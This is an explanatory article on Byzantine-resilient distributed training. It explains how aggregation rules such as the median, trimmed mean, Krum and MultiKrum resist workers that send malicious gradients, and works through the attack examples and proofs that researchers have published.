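# Byzantine-resilient machine learning: training models when some participants may behave arbitrarily

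## How shared training works and why one bad participant can ruin it

Byzantine-resilient machine learning is the study of how to train one model on many machines when some may send wrong or malicious contributions. The name comes from distributed computing, where a machine with a Byzantine fault can fail in any way, such as going silent or sending false messages that look right. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues studied such faults in gradient descent, the procedure behind most modern training, in *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017). They wrote that machine-learning frameworks had largely ignored arbitrary failures until then.

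Training is spread across many machines partly because it requires so much computation. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, a preprint by Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), gives the example of an image classifier that Google reportedly trained on 16,000 processors in 2012. Another reason is that the data are often already in different places. Hospitals may want a joint model without handing over their records, and a phone maker may want to learn from millions of handsets while the data stay where they are. Researchers call this federated learning, and it makes the trust problem worse because nobody vouches for the handsets.

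### One round of training

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, a list of $d$ numbers written as a vector $\theta$. A loss function measures the model's error on the training data. The gradient of the loss is also a vector of $d$ numbers, each giving how fast the error rises as the corresponding parameter increases. A small step against the gradient therefore lowers the error. Computing the gradient on all the data takes a lot of computation, so stochastic gradient descent estimates it from a random sample.

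In the distributed version $n$ workers share the estimating and a server keeps the parameters. Pinot and Gupta (2023), in *Introduction to Robust Machine-Learning*, set out a round as follows:

1. The server sends the current parameters $\theta_t$ to every worker.
2. Worker $i$ draws a sample from its own data, computes the gradient $g_i$ of the loss on that sample, and returns it.
3. The server averages the $n$ vectors and takes a step whose size depends on a learning rate $\gamma$:

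$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \gamma\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i$$

The next round starts from $\theta_{t+1}$. Each worker's gradient is correct on average but noisy, because it is computed from a small sample, and averaging the gradients cancels much of the noise. For well-behaved loss functions, the textbook bound on the error remaining after $T$ rounds with $n$ workers is proportional to $1/(nT)$. Sharing the work is useful because twice as many workers can reach the same accuracy in half the rounds.

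The average is one possible aggregation rule, a function that turns the $n$ received vectors into the single vector the server uses. Most of the research changes this function and leaves the rest of the loop unchanged.

### What the adversary can and cannot do

A worker can misbehave because its software has bugs, its hardware fails, its local dataset is biased or corrupt, or, occasionally, someone has broken into the machine. The theory does not distinguish between these causes. Up to $f$ of the $n$ workers are Byzantine and may send any vector; the others are honest, which means that they follow the protocol on real data. The server does not know which workers are Byzantine. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, El Mhamdi also counts bad data as a bad worker, and uses "worker" for any source of gradients, such as a social media account.

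Pinot and Gupta trace this threat model to Lamport, Shostak and Pease's 1982 paper on the Byzantine generals, an allegory in which commanders must agree on a plan although some are traitors. El Mhamdi describes the machine-learning version of the adversary as "omniscient but not omnipotent". Blanchard and colleagues assume that Byzantine workers know the aggregation rule and the vectors of all the other workers, and that they can collude. *Near-Optimal Resilient Aggregation Rules for Distributed Learning Using 1-Center and 1-Mean Clustering* (2023) states that Byzantine workers cannot make other workers faulty, falsify anyone else's messages, or block traffic between the server and an honest worker.

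The proofs assume an all-seeing adversary, even though few real attackers see that much, because a guarantee against such an adversary also covers every weaker one. El Mhamdi remarks that an attack can prove a system vulnerable but no experiment can prove it resilient. A rule that withstands ten attacks may still fail against an eleventh.

The basic setting also assumes that the server is trustworthy and that the rounds are synchronous, so the server can tell when a message is missing. Blanchard and colleagues have the server treat a missing vector as zero. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021), in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, have it expel the silent worker and lower $n$ and $f$ accordingly, since only a faulty worker stays silent in a synchronous system.

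### Why not simply repeat every computation

A standard way to handle faulty machines in distributed computing is state machine replication, in which several machines carry out the same computation and the correct ones outvote the faulty ones. Outvoting $f$ faulty machines requires $2f+1$ copies of each gradient, so tolerating 10 of them takes 21 machines to do the work of one.

Blanchard and colleagues consider two ways of applying replication to training, and neither works well. In the first, the workers agree on a sample of data and all compute the update from it. The data must then travel to every machine, and every machine repeats the same heavy computation, so distributing the work gains nothing. (In federated learning the data may not travel at all.) In the second, the workers agree only on which update to apply. This takes much less work, but they can't check that the agreed vector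 came from a correct computation on real data, and a Byzantine worker may have proposed it. El Mhamdi calls replicating the workers overkill and accepts replication only for the server, where it requires just a few extra copies of one machine.

A majority vote without replication fails for another reason. Honest workers use different random samples, so they send different vectors, and no two may be alike. The server could take the majority value only if all honest workers sent exactly the same vector, as they would with full gradients on identical data. Otherwise, it has to find the middle of a set of vectors, some of them chosen by an adversary who can see the others.

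### One worker against the average

Suppose five workers train a model with one parameter. Four are honest and send 2, 3, 4 and 7, which average 4. An adversary controls the fifth and wants the server to compute an average of −10. The five values must then add up to −50, and the honest four add up to 16, so the fifth worker sends −66. The server moves the parameter in the wrong direction, two and a half times as far as the honest average would have moved it in the right one. To produce any other average $U$, the adversary sends $5U - 16$.

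Unequal weights do not help. Suppose that the server uses fixed non-zero weights $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ and computes $F = \sum_i \lambda_i g_i$, with vectors of any length. Let worker $n$ be Byzantine and let $U$ be any vector. The worker sends

$$g_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\lambda_i g_i\Big).$$

Substituting this into $F$ cancels the honest terms and gives $F = U$. This result is the first lemma in the paper by Blanchard and colleagues that proposes Krum, an aggregation rule that selects the received vector closest to its nearest neighbours. The server could prevent this attack by setting $\lambda_n = 0$, but it would have to know which worker to ignore.

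The recipe relies on the adversary knowing the other vectors. Without that knowledge, a Byzantine worker can't set the update to a chosen value, but it can wreck the model just as well by sending an enormous vector in any direction.

A sensible server would easily spot a −66 among single digits and throw it out. But discarding a value because of how it compares with the rest is already a non-linear rule, and the result then depends on the cutoff the server chooses. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that a few Byzantine machines can do significant damage with moderate values, which are much harder to detect.

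### Tools from robust statistics

Statisticians have long had estimators that resist outliers. The coordinate-wise median takes the ordinary median of the workers' values separately for each parameter. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean sorts the values for each parameter, drops the $f$ largest and the $f$ smallest, and averages the rest. With the same four honest values, and $f=1$:

| Fifth worker sends | Average | Median | Trimmed mean |
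|---|---|---|---|
| −66 | −10 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.67 |
| 1,000 | 203.2 | 4 | 4.67 |

Whatever the fifth worker sends, the median stays between 3 and 4 and the trimmed mean between 3 and 4.67. With more than one parameter, these rules can return a vector that no worker sent. In an example from Pinot and Gupta, five workers send (3, 6), (1, 2), (3, 4), (6, 3) and (8, 1). The median is (3, 3) and the trimmed mean is (4, 3).

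The geometric median treats each vector as a whole. It is the point with the smallest sum of distances to the received vectors:

$$\mathrm{GM}(g_1,\dots,g_n) \in \arg\min_{y}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert y-g_i\rVert$$

The average minimises the sum of *squared* distances to the vectors, which makes it vulnerable because a vector twice as far away pulls twice as hard. Minimising the sum of plain distances instead gives every vector the same pull at any distance, so an adversary gains no extra pull by sending an extreme vector.

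Statisticians compare such estimators by their breakdown point, the smallest fraction of the inputs that an adversary must control to push the result arbitrarily far. For the average of $n$ values it is $1/n$. The trimmed mean above tolerates one bad worker in five but not two. If two workers send −1,000 and the honest ones send 2, 3 and 4, trimming removes only one of the bad values and the result is about −332. The median of those five numbers is 2, which an honest worker sent, but three bad workers could push the median arbitrarily far too.

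Staying within bounds has a price. Yin and colleagues work it out for the case where all the data come from one distribution and the loss is strongly convex, that is, bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Let each of $n$ workers hold $p$ data points and let a fraction $\alpha$ of the workers be Byzantine. Then, up to constants and logarithmic factors, no algorithm can guarantee an error in the parameters below

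$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p}}\Big(\alpha + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\Big).$$

The trimmed mean attains this rate, and so does the median once each worker holds at least about as many data points as there are workers. The second term in the bracket shrinks as more workers join, as usual with averaging, but the first does not if the proportion of Byzantine workers stays the same. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the two terms are equal with 100 workers. Beyond that the first term dominates, so a much better model requires more data per worker or a smaller proportion of Byzantine workers.

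### Why half is the limit

Liu and colleagues prove that when at least half the workers are Byzantine ($f \ge n/2$), no deterministic algorithm can guarantee an output within any fixed distance $\varepsilon$ of the point that minimises the honest workers' total loss. This is because the server cannot tell two situations apart.

Take $n = 10$ and $f = 5$. Workers 1 to 5 behave throughout like honest workers whose data put the best model at point $A$. Workers 6 to 10 behave like honest workers whose data put it at point $B$, more than $2\varepsilon$ from $A$. Either group could be the honest one, with the other group lying. The server receives the same messages in both situations, so a deterministic algorithm returns the same model in both. That model cannot be within $\varepsilon$ of both $A$ and $B$, so the algorithm fails in at least one situation. The argument holds for any $\varepsilon$,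 so accepting a less accurate model does not help. A randomised algorithm also succeeds at most half the time in at least one of the two situations.

The argument assumes that the server has no trusted data of its own to check against. A small amount would break the tie, and Yin and colleagues mention "semi-verified" methods that learn even when most of the data are adversarial. Without trusted data, no rule can work unless $f < n/2$, and many rules need a larger honest majority. This limit is still looser than the one for the Byzantine generals, fewer than a third of whom can be traitors if messages are unsigned, because the trusted server sends every participant the same message.

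### Two questions to keep apart

We can judge any defence by whether the combined gradient is close to the one honest participants would produce, and by whether the trained model is sound.

Resistance to attack is not enough to make a gradient useful. As Yin and colleagues observe, a server that always outputs zero is perfectly safe from Byzantine workers and learns nothing. A guarantee has to tie the output to the honest vectors. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, do this with a single number, the robustness coefficient $\kappa$. A rule $F$ has coefficient $\kappa$ if, for all possible inputs and for every set $S$ of $n-f$ workers who might be the honest ones,

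$$\lVert F(g_1,\dots,g_n) - \bar g_S\rVert^2 \;\le\; \kappa\cdot\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert g_i - \bar g_S\rVert^2,$$

where $\bar g_S$ is the average over $S$. In words, the squared error is at most $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest vectors. No rule has a $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$. That is one third for one Byzantine worker in five, and it grows without bound as $f$ approaches half of $n$.

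This inequality concerns a single round. For the end of training, Allouah and colleagues call an algorithm $(f,\varepsilon)$-Byzantine resilient if, despite $f$ Byzantine workers, it outputs parameters at which the squared length of the honest workers' average gradient is at most $\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon = 0$, those parameters are a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. The parameters with the lowest loss would be better, but finding them is computationally intractable in general for neural networks. *Byzantine Machine Learning*, a primer on the field, describes the goal as an accurate model, but reaching a stationary point does not guarantee one.

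An error that looks harmless in one round can determine the final model. Suppose that the server in the five-worker example uses the median and the fifth worker always sends a hugely negative number. At the start, the median is 3 and the honest average is 4, so the model moves in the right direction but a little slowly. Suppose also that the honest gradients all fall by the same amount as the parameter improves. When they reach −1, 0, 1 and 4, the median is 0 and training stops. The honest average is still 1, so the model should have moved further based on the honest workers' data, but more rounds will not move it.

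Even if training had reached an exact stationary point, we would not know from that how the model treats any particular input. A model with zero average gradient could still read ordinary road signs correctly but misread one when someone puts a particular sticker on it.

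## Krum, the first aggregation rule proved to tolerate Byzantine workers

The median and the trimmed mean are old estimators, but estimating an average well does not prove that training works. In 2017 Blanchard and colleagues proved that it does with a new rule, Krum, and argued that this was the first provably Byzantine-resilient algorithm for distributed stochastic gradient descent. Earlier work by Su and Vaidya dealt with models that have a single parameter. Distributed computing also had a method for machines to agree on a common vector, but with $n$ machines and $d$ dimensions, each machine's work grows like $n^d$. Blanchard and colleagues consider that reasonable for robots meeting in two or three dimensions but unworkable for machine learning, citing a model with 160 billion parameters. They named Krum after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine empire.

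### How Krum selects a vector

Honest workers who draw their samples from the same data all estimate the same gradient, so their vectors should lie near one another. Krum uses this as follows:

1. For each received vector $g_i$, the server computes the squared distance to every other received vector.
2. It keeps the $n-f-2$ smallest of these distances and adds them up. The sum is the score of worker $i$:

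$$s(i)=\sum_{j\in N(i)}\lVert g_i-g_j\rVert^2,$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of the $n-f-2$ vectors nearest to $g_i$, not counting $g_i$ itself.

3. It outputs the vector with the lowest score and ignores the rest. If two workers tie, the one with the smaller number wins.

The guarantee requires $n > 2f+2$, so 7 workers can include up to 2 Byzantine ones, 11 can include up to 4, and 100 can include up to 48. The maximum proportion approaches one half as $n$ grows, which is why Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues write in *Brief Announcement* of tolerating "(asymptotically) up to half" of the workers.

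The requirement stops Byzantine workers from getting low scores just by sending similar vectors. Suppose that all $f$ of them send the same vector. Each copy then has $f-1$ neighbours at distance zero, but its score includes the distances to at least $f+1$ neighbours, so at least two of those neighbours are honest vectors. If the shared vector is far from the honest ones, those two distances alone give it a high score.

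Take $n=7$ and $f=2$, with one parameter. The honest workers send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, which average 1.02, and the two Byzantine workers both send 50. The average of all seven values is 15.0. For Krum, each score adds up the squared distances to $7-2-2=3$ neighbours:

| Value | Three nearest neighbours | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 1.0, 0.7, 1.1 | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 0.9, 1.1, 0.7 | 0.11 |
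| 1.1 | 1.0, 0.9, 1.4 | 0.14 |
| 1.4 | 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 | 0.50 |
| 50 (both) | 50, 1.4, 1.1 | 4,753 |

Krum outputs 0.9.

Nearly all of Krum's computation is for the distances between vectors. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and each distance uses all $d$ coordinates, so the computation grows like $n^2d$, compared with $nd$ for averaging. With 100 workers, the server computes 4,950 distances in every round. This takes far more computation than adding 100 vectors, but the amount per parameter does not depend on the size of the model.

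### Why distant vectors must not count

Selecting the vector with the smallest total squared distance to *all* the others, which may seem simpler, tolerates one Byzantine worker but not two, because two can take different roles in the attack.

One of them sends 50, as before. The other sends the value $b$ that equals the average of all seven, so $b = (5.1 + 50 + b)/7$, which gives $b \approx 9.18$. Since the average minimises the total squared distance, no other value can have a smaller total. The total for 9.18 is about 1,999, compared with about 2,423 for the best honest value, 1.4. The server would therefore select 9.18, nine times the honest average. The server would not select 50, but that value moves the average away from the honest values, which allows the second worker's value to be selected.

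Krum still outputs 0.9. The three nearest neighbours of every honest value are honest, so neither Byzantine value affects the score of any honest value. The value 9.18 has a score of about 193.

Another safe option is to examine every subset of $n-f$ vectors and keep the one with the smallest diameter. Blanchard and colleagues rejected it because the number of subsets grows too quickly. There are 165 ways to choose 8 workers out of 11, but about $3\times10^{25}$ ways to choose 70 out of 100. Krum provides much of the same protection by examining one neighbourhood per worker.

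Krum can still select a Byzantine vector. If both Byzantine workers send 1.39, each is at distance zero from the other and close to the honest value 1.4, so each scores 0.084, just below the 0.09 scored by the honest value 0.9. Krum then outputs 1.39, although the honest average is 1.02. The adversary has shifted the output, but only by staying within the range of honest values. This gives it little leeway when the model has one parameter, but enough with millions of parameters to allow a separate attack on rules that rely on distance.

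### What the guarantee promises

Blanchard and colleagues therefore do not promise that Krum selects an honest worker. They promise that its output is useful on average, whoever sent it. Let $g$ be the true gradient and $G$ an honest worker's random estimate of it, with average $g$. All honest estimates are independent and come from the same distribution. A rule $F$ is *$(\alpha,f)$-Byzantine resilient*, for an angle $\alpha$ between 0 and 90 degrees, if it satisfies two conditions whatever the $f$ Byzantine workers send and whichever places they occupy among the $n$:

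$$\text{(i)}\quad \langle \mathbb{E}F,\,g\rangle \;\ge\; (1-\sin\alpha)\,\lVert g\rVert^2 \;>\;0;$$

(ii) for $r=2,3,4$, the average of $\lVert F\rVert^r$ is at most a fixed linear combination of products $\mathbb{E}\lVert G\rVert^{r_1}\mathbb{E}\lVert G\rVert^{r_2}\cdots$ whose exponents add up to $r$.

Condition (i) concerns the direction of the average output $\mathbb{E}F$. When the inner product $\langle \mathbb{E}F, g\rangle$ is positive, the average output points to the same side as the true gradient $g$, so a small step against the average output lowers the loss. The angle $\alpha$ comes from the fact that condition (i) holds if the average output lies within a ball of radius $\lVert g\rVert\sin\alpha$ around $g$. When $\alpha$ is small, this ball keeps the average output close to $g$.

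Condition (ii) limits the size of the rule's output, bounding its second, third and fourth moments in terms of those of honest gradients. Without this bound, a rule could point the right way on average and still occasionally output a vector large enough to throw the model far off course. Convergence proofs for ordinary stochastic gradient descent use the same kind of bound.

To show that Krum satisfies condition (i), Blanchard and colleagues bound the distance between its output and the honest vectors. Let $s$ denote the noise, the typical distance between an honest gradient $G$ and the true gradient $g$ (formally, $s^2$ is the average of $\lVert G-g\rVert^2$). The squared distance between two honest vectors then averages $2s^2$, which covers the rounds in which Krum selects an honest worker.

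The difficult rounds are those in which Krum selects a Byzantine vector $b$, which the adversary may have computed from everyone else's. Since $b$ has the lowest score, its score is no higher than that of any honest vector $h$. Byzantine neighbours could inflate the score of $h$ too, but only to a limited extent. Because $h$ has only $n-f-2$ neighbours, $f+1$ other vectors are not among them. At most $f$ of those are Byzantine, so at least one is honest, and it is at least as far from $h$ as every neighbour is. Distances between honest vectors therefore limit the score of $h$, which limits the score of $b$ and so the distance from $b$ to its honest neighbours. Blanchard and colleagues compare this to the median, which always has honest values on both sides when fewer than half the values are bad.

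### The noise condition

The bound is useful only if honest vectors are close together relative to the length of the gradient. Adding up the terms of the proof gives the requirement $\eta(n,f)\,s < \lVert g\rVert$, with

$$\eta(n,f)^2=2\left[\frac{f\,\big((f+1)(n-f-1)-1\big)}{n-2f-2}+n-f\right],$$

and the angle then follows from $\sin\alpha=\eta(n,f)\,s/\lVert g\rVert$.

For $n=11$ and $f=3$, the fraction is $81/3=27$, the bracket is $35$, and $\eta=\sqrt{70}\approx 8.4$, so the noise must stay below about 12% of the gradient's length. If it is 10%, then $\sin\alpha\approx0.84$, and condition (i) guarantees only that the component of Krum's expected output along the true gradient is at least about 16% of the gradient's length.

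The limit on noise gets stricter as workers are added, even if the proportion of Byzantine workers stays the same. With 110 workers, 30 of them Byzantine, the noise must stay below about $1/57$ of the gradient. This is odd for distributed training, which adds workers to cope with noise. The limit tightens partly because the proof adds up an error term for every honest worker that Krum might select, although Krum selects only one. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether a smaller factor would be enough.

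The condition is also sufficient but not necessary. In the seven-worker example, $\eta\approx7.3$ and the honest average is about 1, so the theorem requires noise below 0.14. The honest values spread by about 0.23, so the theorem does not cover that round, yet Krum handled the values at 50 without difficulty.

A worker can reduce its noise by computing the gradient on a larger sample, called a mini-batch. But the noise falls only with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as much computation. (Momentum, a running average of past gradients, is a cheaper way to reduce it.)

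### What happens near a stationary point

The gradient should shrink during training, but the noise need not, because the honest workers still draw different samples. Early on, the gradient may have length 10 and the noise length 1, which satisfies the condition for 11 workers and 3 Byzantine ones. If the gradient then shrinks to 5 while the noise stays at 1, the condition fails. With a fixed sample size, the theorem therefore stops applying before the model reaches a stationary point, unless the noise happens to vanish there. To keep the condition satisfied, the workers would have to quadruple their sample size each time the gradient halved.

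In their convergence theorem for Krum, Blanchard and colleagues assume a smooth, non-negative loss and learning rates whose sum is infinite but whose squares have a finite sum, such as rates proportional to $1/t$ in round $t$. They also assume that, far from the origin, the gradient is not small and points roughly outward, so each step tends to move the parameters back toward it. From these assumptions and the noise condition, they prove that the gradient converges to zero with probability 1.

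However, the theorem assumes the noise condition at *every* setting of the parameters. At a stationary point the gradient is zero, so the noise would have to be zero too. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge this and interpret the result more weakly, as showing that the parameters reach an "almost flat" basin where the gradient is at most $\eta s$ long. Inside the basin, Byzantine workers can use the noise to bias the server's choice.

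The basin is "almost flat" only relative to the noise in a single worker's gradient. With 11 workers, 3 of them Byzantine, it includes every point where the gradient is up to 8.4 times as long as that noise. The theorem also doesn't limit how many rounds the model may take to reach the basin. It rules out the kind of failure that a single Byzantine worker can cause under averaging, but guarantees little about how good the final model will be.

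### Experiments on digits and spam

Blanchard and colleagues also tested Krum in training. Some simulated attackers were omniscient and sent a scaled-up version of the opposite of the true gradient. Under attack, training failed with averaging, but the model continued to learn with Krum.

The conference published its referees' reports on the submitted draft, which describe the tests and their limits in more detail. Blanchard and colleagues used MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and spambase, a set of 4,601 emails for training spam filters. Honest workers computed each gradient on only three examples. Krum did better than averaging when a third of the workers were Byzantine, but one referee wrote that it "lags far behind simple averaging" when none were.

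That referee voted against the paper and argued that averaging would remain very competitive at realistic failure rates. The argument holds for machines that occasionally make small errors, but not for an adversary, since one malicious worker out of a thousand is enough to control an average. Still, Krum's loss of accuracy is a real drawback, because it occurs in every round, even when no attacker is present.

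Another referee objected that both datasets fit on one machine, so nobody would need distributed training for them, and suggested a convolutional network on colour photographs as a better test. The experiment on the cost of resilience reported the error after 500 rounds. With 100 examples per gradient and one gradient used per round, training used 50,000 examples, less than one pass through MNIST. The results therefore describe an early phase of training, when gradients are still long and the noise condition is easiest to meet. They do not show how Krum behaves in the flat region where the theorem's guarantee ends.

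### One gradient wastes the rest

Krum performs poorly without an attack because it keeps only one worker's estimate and discards the rest. If eight honest workers send independent estimates, their average has one eighth of the variance of a single estimate. By using only one of the eight, Krum gives up most of the noise reduction that makes sharing the work useful.

El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019) express the objection as a slowdown relative to averaging. When every worker is honest, Krum may progress at only $1/n$ of the speed of averaging. A rule that fully used the $n-f$ workers it can count on would progress at $(n-f)/n$ of that speed. With 11 workers and $f=3$, the two fractions are $1/11$ and $8/11$.

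In 2017, Blanchard and colleagues described two versions of MultiKrum, which addresses Krum's reliance on a single vector by averaging several. In the first, the server runs Krum, removes the selected vector, and repeats this on the rest until it has $m$ vectors to average. Their proof for this version holds only "for large enough $n$" and requires $n-m>2f+2$, so with 11 workers and $f=3$, $m$ can be at most 2. Repeating the selection also multiplies the computation by $m$.

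The version that practitioners adopted is simpler: compute all the scores once and average the $m$ vectors with the lowest ones, usually with $m=n-f$. Blanchard and colleagues mentioned it but left its resilience unproved. In the seven-worker example with two values at 50, the five lowest scores belong to the five honest workers, so MultiKrum with $m=5$ outputs 1.02, exactly the honest average. The next table compares the rules under the three attacks described above:

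| Byzantine values | Average | Krum | MultiKrum, $m=5$ | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 15.01 | 0.9 | 1.02 | 1.1 | 1.17 |
| 50 and 9.18 | 9.18 | 0.9 | 1.02 | 1.1 | 1.17 |
| 1.39 and 1.39 | 1.13 | 1.39 | 1.22 | 1.1 | 1.16 |

In the last row, MultiKrum includes both Byzantine values and drops the honest 0.7 and 1.1, but the three honest values it keeps reduce the damage. The plain average does even better because the attack targets Krum. A table like this can't rank the rules, because each rule has its own worst attack.

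A conference referee complained that setting $m$ to the number of honest machines is a "strongly omniscient choice", since nobody knows how many adversaries there are. This is only partly fair, because $f$ is the assumed maximum number of Byzantine workers, not the true number, and Krum already needs it to compute its scores. If fewer workers are Byzantine than assumed, the only harm is that MultiKrum discards a few honest vectors. But the referee was right that the experiment should have tried other values of $m$.

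### The rates for the median and the trimmed mean

The older estimators can do without a noise condition of this kind. In the setting of Yin and colleagues, with $p$ data points per worker and a Byzantine fraction $\alpha$ (not Krum's angle), the trimmed mean attains the best possible rate, as the previous section reported. Their bound for the median has one more term:

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt p}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}+\frac1p.$$

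The extra $1/p$ term in the median's bound matters when each worker holds little data. Suppose 10 of 100 workers are Byzantine. With 25 data points per worker, the first two terms add up to 0.04 and the extra term is also 0.04, so the median's bound is twice the trimmed mean's. With 10,000 data points per worker, the first two terms add up to 0.002 and the extra term is only 0.0001. However, the trimmed mean requires the server to know a bound on the number of Byzantine workers to decide how much to trim, while the median does not.

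These rates describe progress that Krum's theorem does not cover. Extra workers reduce the middle term but make Krum's noise condition harder to satisfy. The comparison is uneven, though, because Yin and colleagues obtain their rates for a bowl-shaped loss, while Blanchard and colleagues allow losses with many hollows and ridges, such as those of neural networks. Comparing the rules themselves requires a measure that does not depend on the loss.

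### The robustness coefficient

The inequality of Allouah and colleagues from the previous section provides such a measure, but a rule that satisfies it with $\kappa=5$ also satisfies it with any larger value. A large published $\kappa$ may therefore mean that the rule is weak or only that the proof is loose.

Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues removed the ambiguity in February 2026, in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, a paper on MultiKrum that shares its main title with the primer mentioned earlier. They define the robustness coefficient as the smallest value that works:

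$$\kappa^\star(F)=\sup_{g_1,\dots,g_n,\;S}\;\frac{\lVert F(g_1,\dots,g_n)-\bar g_S\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert g_i-\bar g_S\rVert^2}.$$

The fraction is the squared error divided by the honest variance, as in the inequality, and the supremum is its least upper bound over all inputs and all sets $S$ of $n-f$ workers. The definition excludes sets whose vectors are all equal, because their variance is zero. In the convergence results of Allouah and colleagues, the error left at the end of training grows in proportion to the coefficient.

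Every example with $n$ vectors gives a lower bound on $\kappa^\star$. In the seven-worker case where both Byzantine workers send 1.39, Krum's squared error is $0.37^2\approx0.137$ and the honest variance is 0.0536, so Krum's coefficient for $n=7$ and $f=2$ is at least 2.55. An upper bound is much harder to prove because it has to hold for every possible input.

Allouah and colleagues had already bounded the coefficient for several rules. Ignoring constant factors, their bounds are $1+\frac{f}{n-2f}$ for Krum, the square of that for the median, and $\frac{f}{n-2f}\big(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\big)$ for the trimmed mean. With one Byzantine worker in 100, these are about 1.01, 1.02 and 0.01. The trimmed mean stays close to the honest average because in this case it discards only two values per parameter and averages the other 98. Krum cannot stay this close because it returns a single worker's vector.

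### The 2026 proof for MultiKrum

By then engineers had used MultiKrum for years. Bareilles and colleagues list several published comparisons in which it beat Krum in both robustness and speed, and some papers no longer test Krum. Bareilles and colleagues present their result as the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. El Mhamdi and other colleagues had already claimed a proof in 2019 that training with it converges, so the new part is the bound on the coefficient.

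The proof first shows that the selected vectors have an average score of at most twice the honest variance. Bareilles and colleagues define a vector's score as its average squared distance to the $n-f$ nearest vectors. The selected vectors have the lowest scores, so their average score cannot exceed that of the honest vectors. An honest vector's score cannot exceed its average squared distance to the honest set, since its nearest vectors are at least as close. Averaged over all honest pairs, that squared distance is exactly twice the honest variance.

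It remains to turn a low score into a small distance from the honest average. The $n-f$ vectors nearest to any point share at least $n-2f$ members with the honest set, because at most $f$ of them are Byzantine. A point that is close to its neighbours is thus close to a good number of honest vectors, and those cannot all be far from the honest average. The resulting bound is

$$\kappa^\star\le(\sqrt2+1)^2\,\frac{n-f}{n-2f}\approx5.83\,\frac{n-f}{n-2f}$$

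for every $m$ from 1 to $n-f$. Krum is the case $m=1$.

For larger $m$ the bound improves, because no more than $f$ of the $m$ selected vectors can be Byzantine and the honest ones dilute them. At $m=n-f$ it becomes

$$\kappa^\star\le\frac{n-f}{n-2f}\left(\sqrt{\frac{n-2f}{n-f}}+\sqrt{\frac{2f}{n-f}}+\frac{f}{n-f}\right)^2.$$

If Byzantine workers are rare, the bound starts to improve once $m$ exceeds about 17% of $n$. With 11 workers and $f=3$, it stays at 9.33 up to $m=5$ and starts to improve only at $m=6$, where it is barely lower, before falling to 7.74 at $m=7$ and 6.60 at $m=8$. This partly answers the referee who wanted to see other values of $m$, and the largest value gives the lowest bound.

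The lower bounds come from small examples. For Krum with $n=11$ and $f=3$, suppose five honest workers send 1, three send 0, and the three Byzantine workers copy the honest minority by sending 0. The zeros outnumber the ones by six to five, so Krum outputs 0, although the honest average is 5/8. Dividing the squared error by the honest variance of 15/64 gives 1.67.

For MultiKrum, let three honest workers send −1, five honest workers send 0, and the three Byzantine workers send a number just below 1. The zeros have the lowest scores, followed by the Byzantine values, which are slightly closer to the zeros than the −1s are. With $m=8$, MultiKrum discards the three honest workers at −1 and averages the five zeros with the three Byzantine values, which gives about 3/8. The honest average is −3/8. The ratio is 2.4, four times the floor of 0.6 for any rule with these numbers of workers.

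The table gives the proved ranges for this case and for two with fewer Byzantine workers:

| | $n=11,\ f=3$ | $n=100,\ f=10$ | $n=1{,}000,\ f=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1.67 to 9.33 | 1.20 to 6.56 | 1.00 to 5.83 |
| MultiKrum, $m=n-f$ | 2.40 to 6.60 | 0.50 to 2.62 | 0.004 to 1.09 |

The ranges overlap in all three columns. With 11 workers, Krum's true coefficient could be 2 and MultiKrum's 6, or Krum's could be 9 and MultiKrum's 3. The proof shows that MultiKrum is robust and has a better worst-case guarantee than Krum, but not that its actual worst case is better. Bareilles and colleagues write that MultiKrum's bounds are never worse than Krum's. This is true of the upper bounds, but MultiKrum's lower bound is higher in the first column.

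The case for MultiKrum is clearer when few workers are Byzantine. Even with one Byzantine worker in 1,000, Krum's coefficient stays near or above 1 because Krum selects one vector and discards those of the other honest workers. MultiKrum's coefficient could be close to zero in this case, since it can average 999 vectors, but nobody has proved that it is. The upper bound is certainly loose when few workers are Byzantine. With $f=0$ and $m=n$, MultiKrum is the plain average and makes no error, yet the bound is still 1.

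The bounds are for a slightly different rule from the one published in 2017. Bareilles and colleagues score each vector using $n-f-1$ neighbours besides the vector itself, while the original rule uses $n-f-2$. They treat the two definitions as the same, but the outputs can differ. In the first example, adding one neighbour to each score makes Krum select 1.0 instead of 0.9. Their version needs only $n>2f$. They did not determine the exact coefficients of the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median, so it is still unknown how these rules compare with MultiKrum in the worst case.

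## Bulyan and the weakness of distance in high dimension

Krum's theorem guarantees that training reaches a region where the gradient is close to zero. A neural network's loss has many such regions, and some of them correspond to bad models. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, showed how an adversary can exploit this so that training still converges as guaranteed, but to a useless model.

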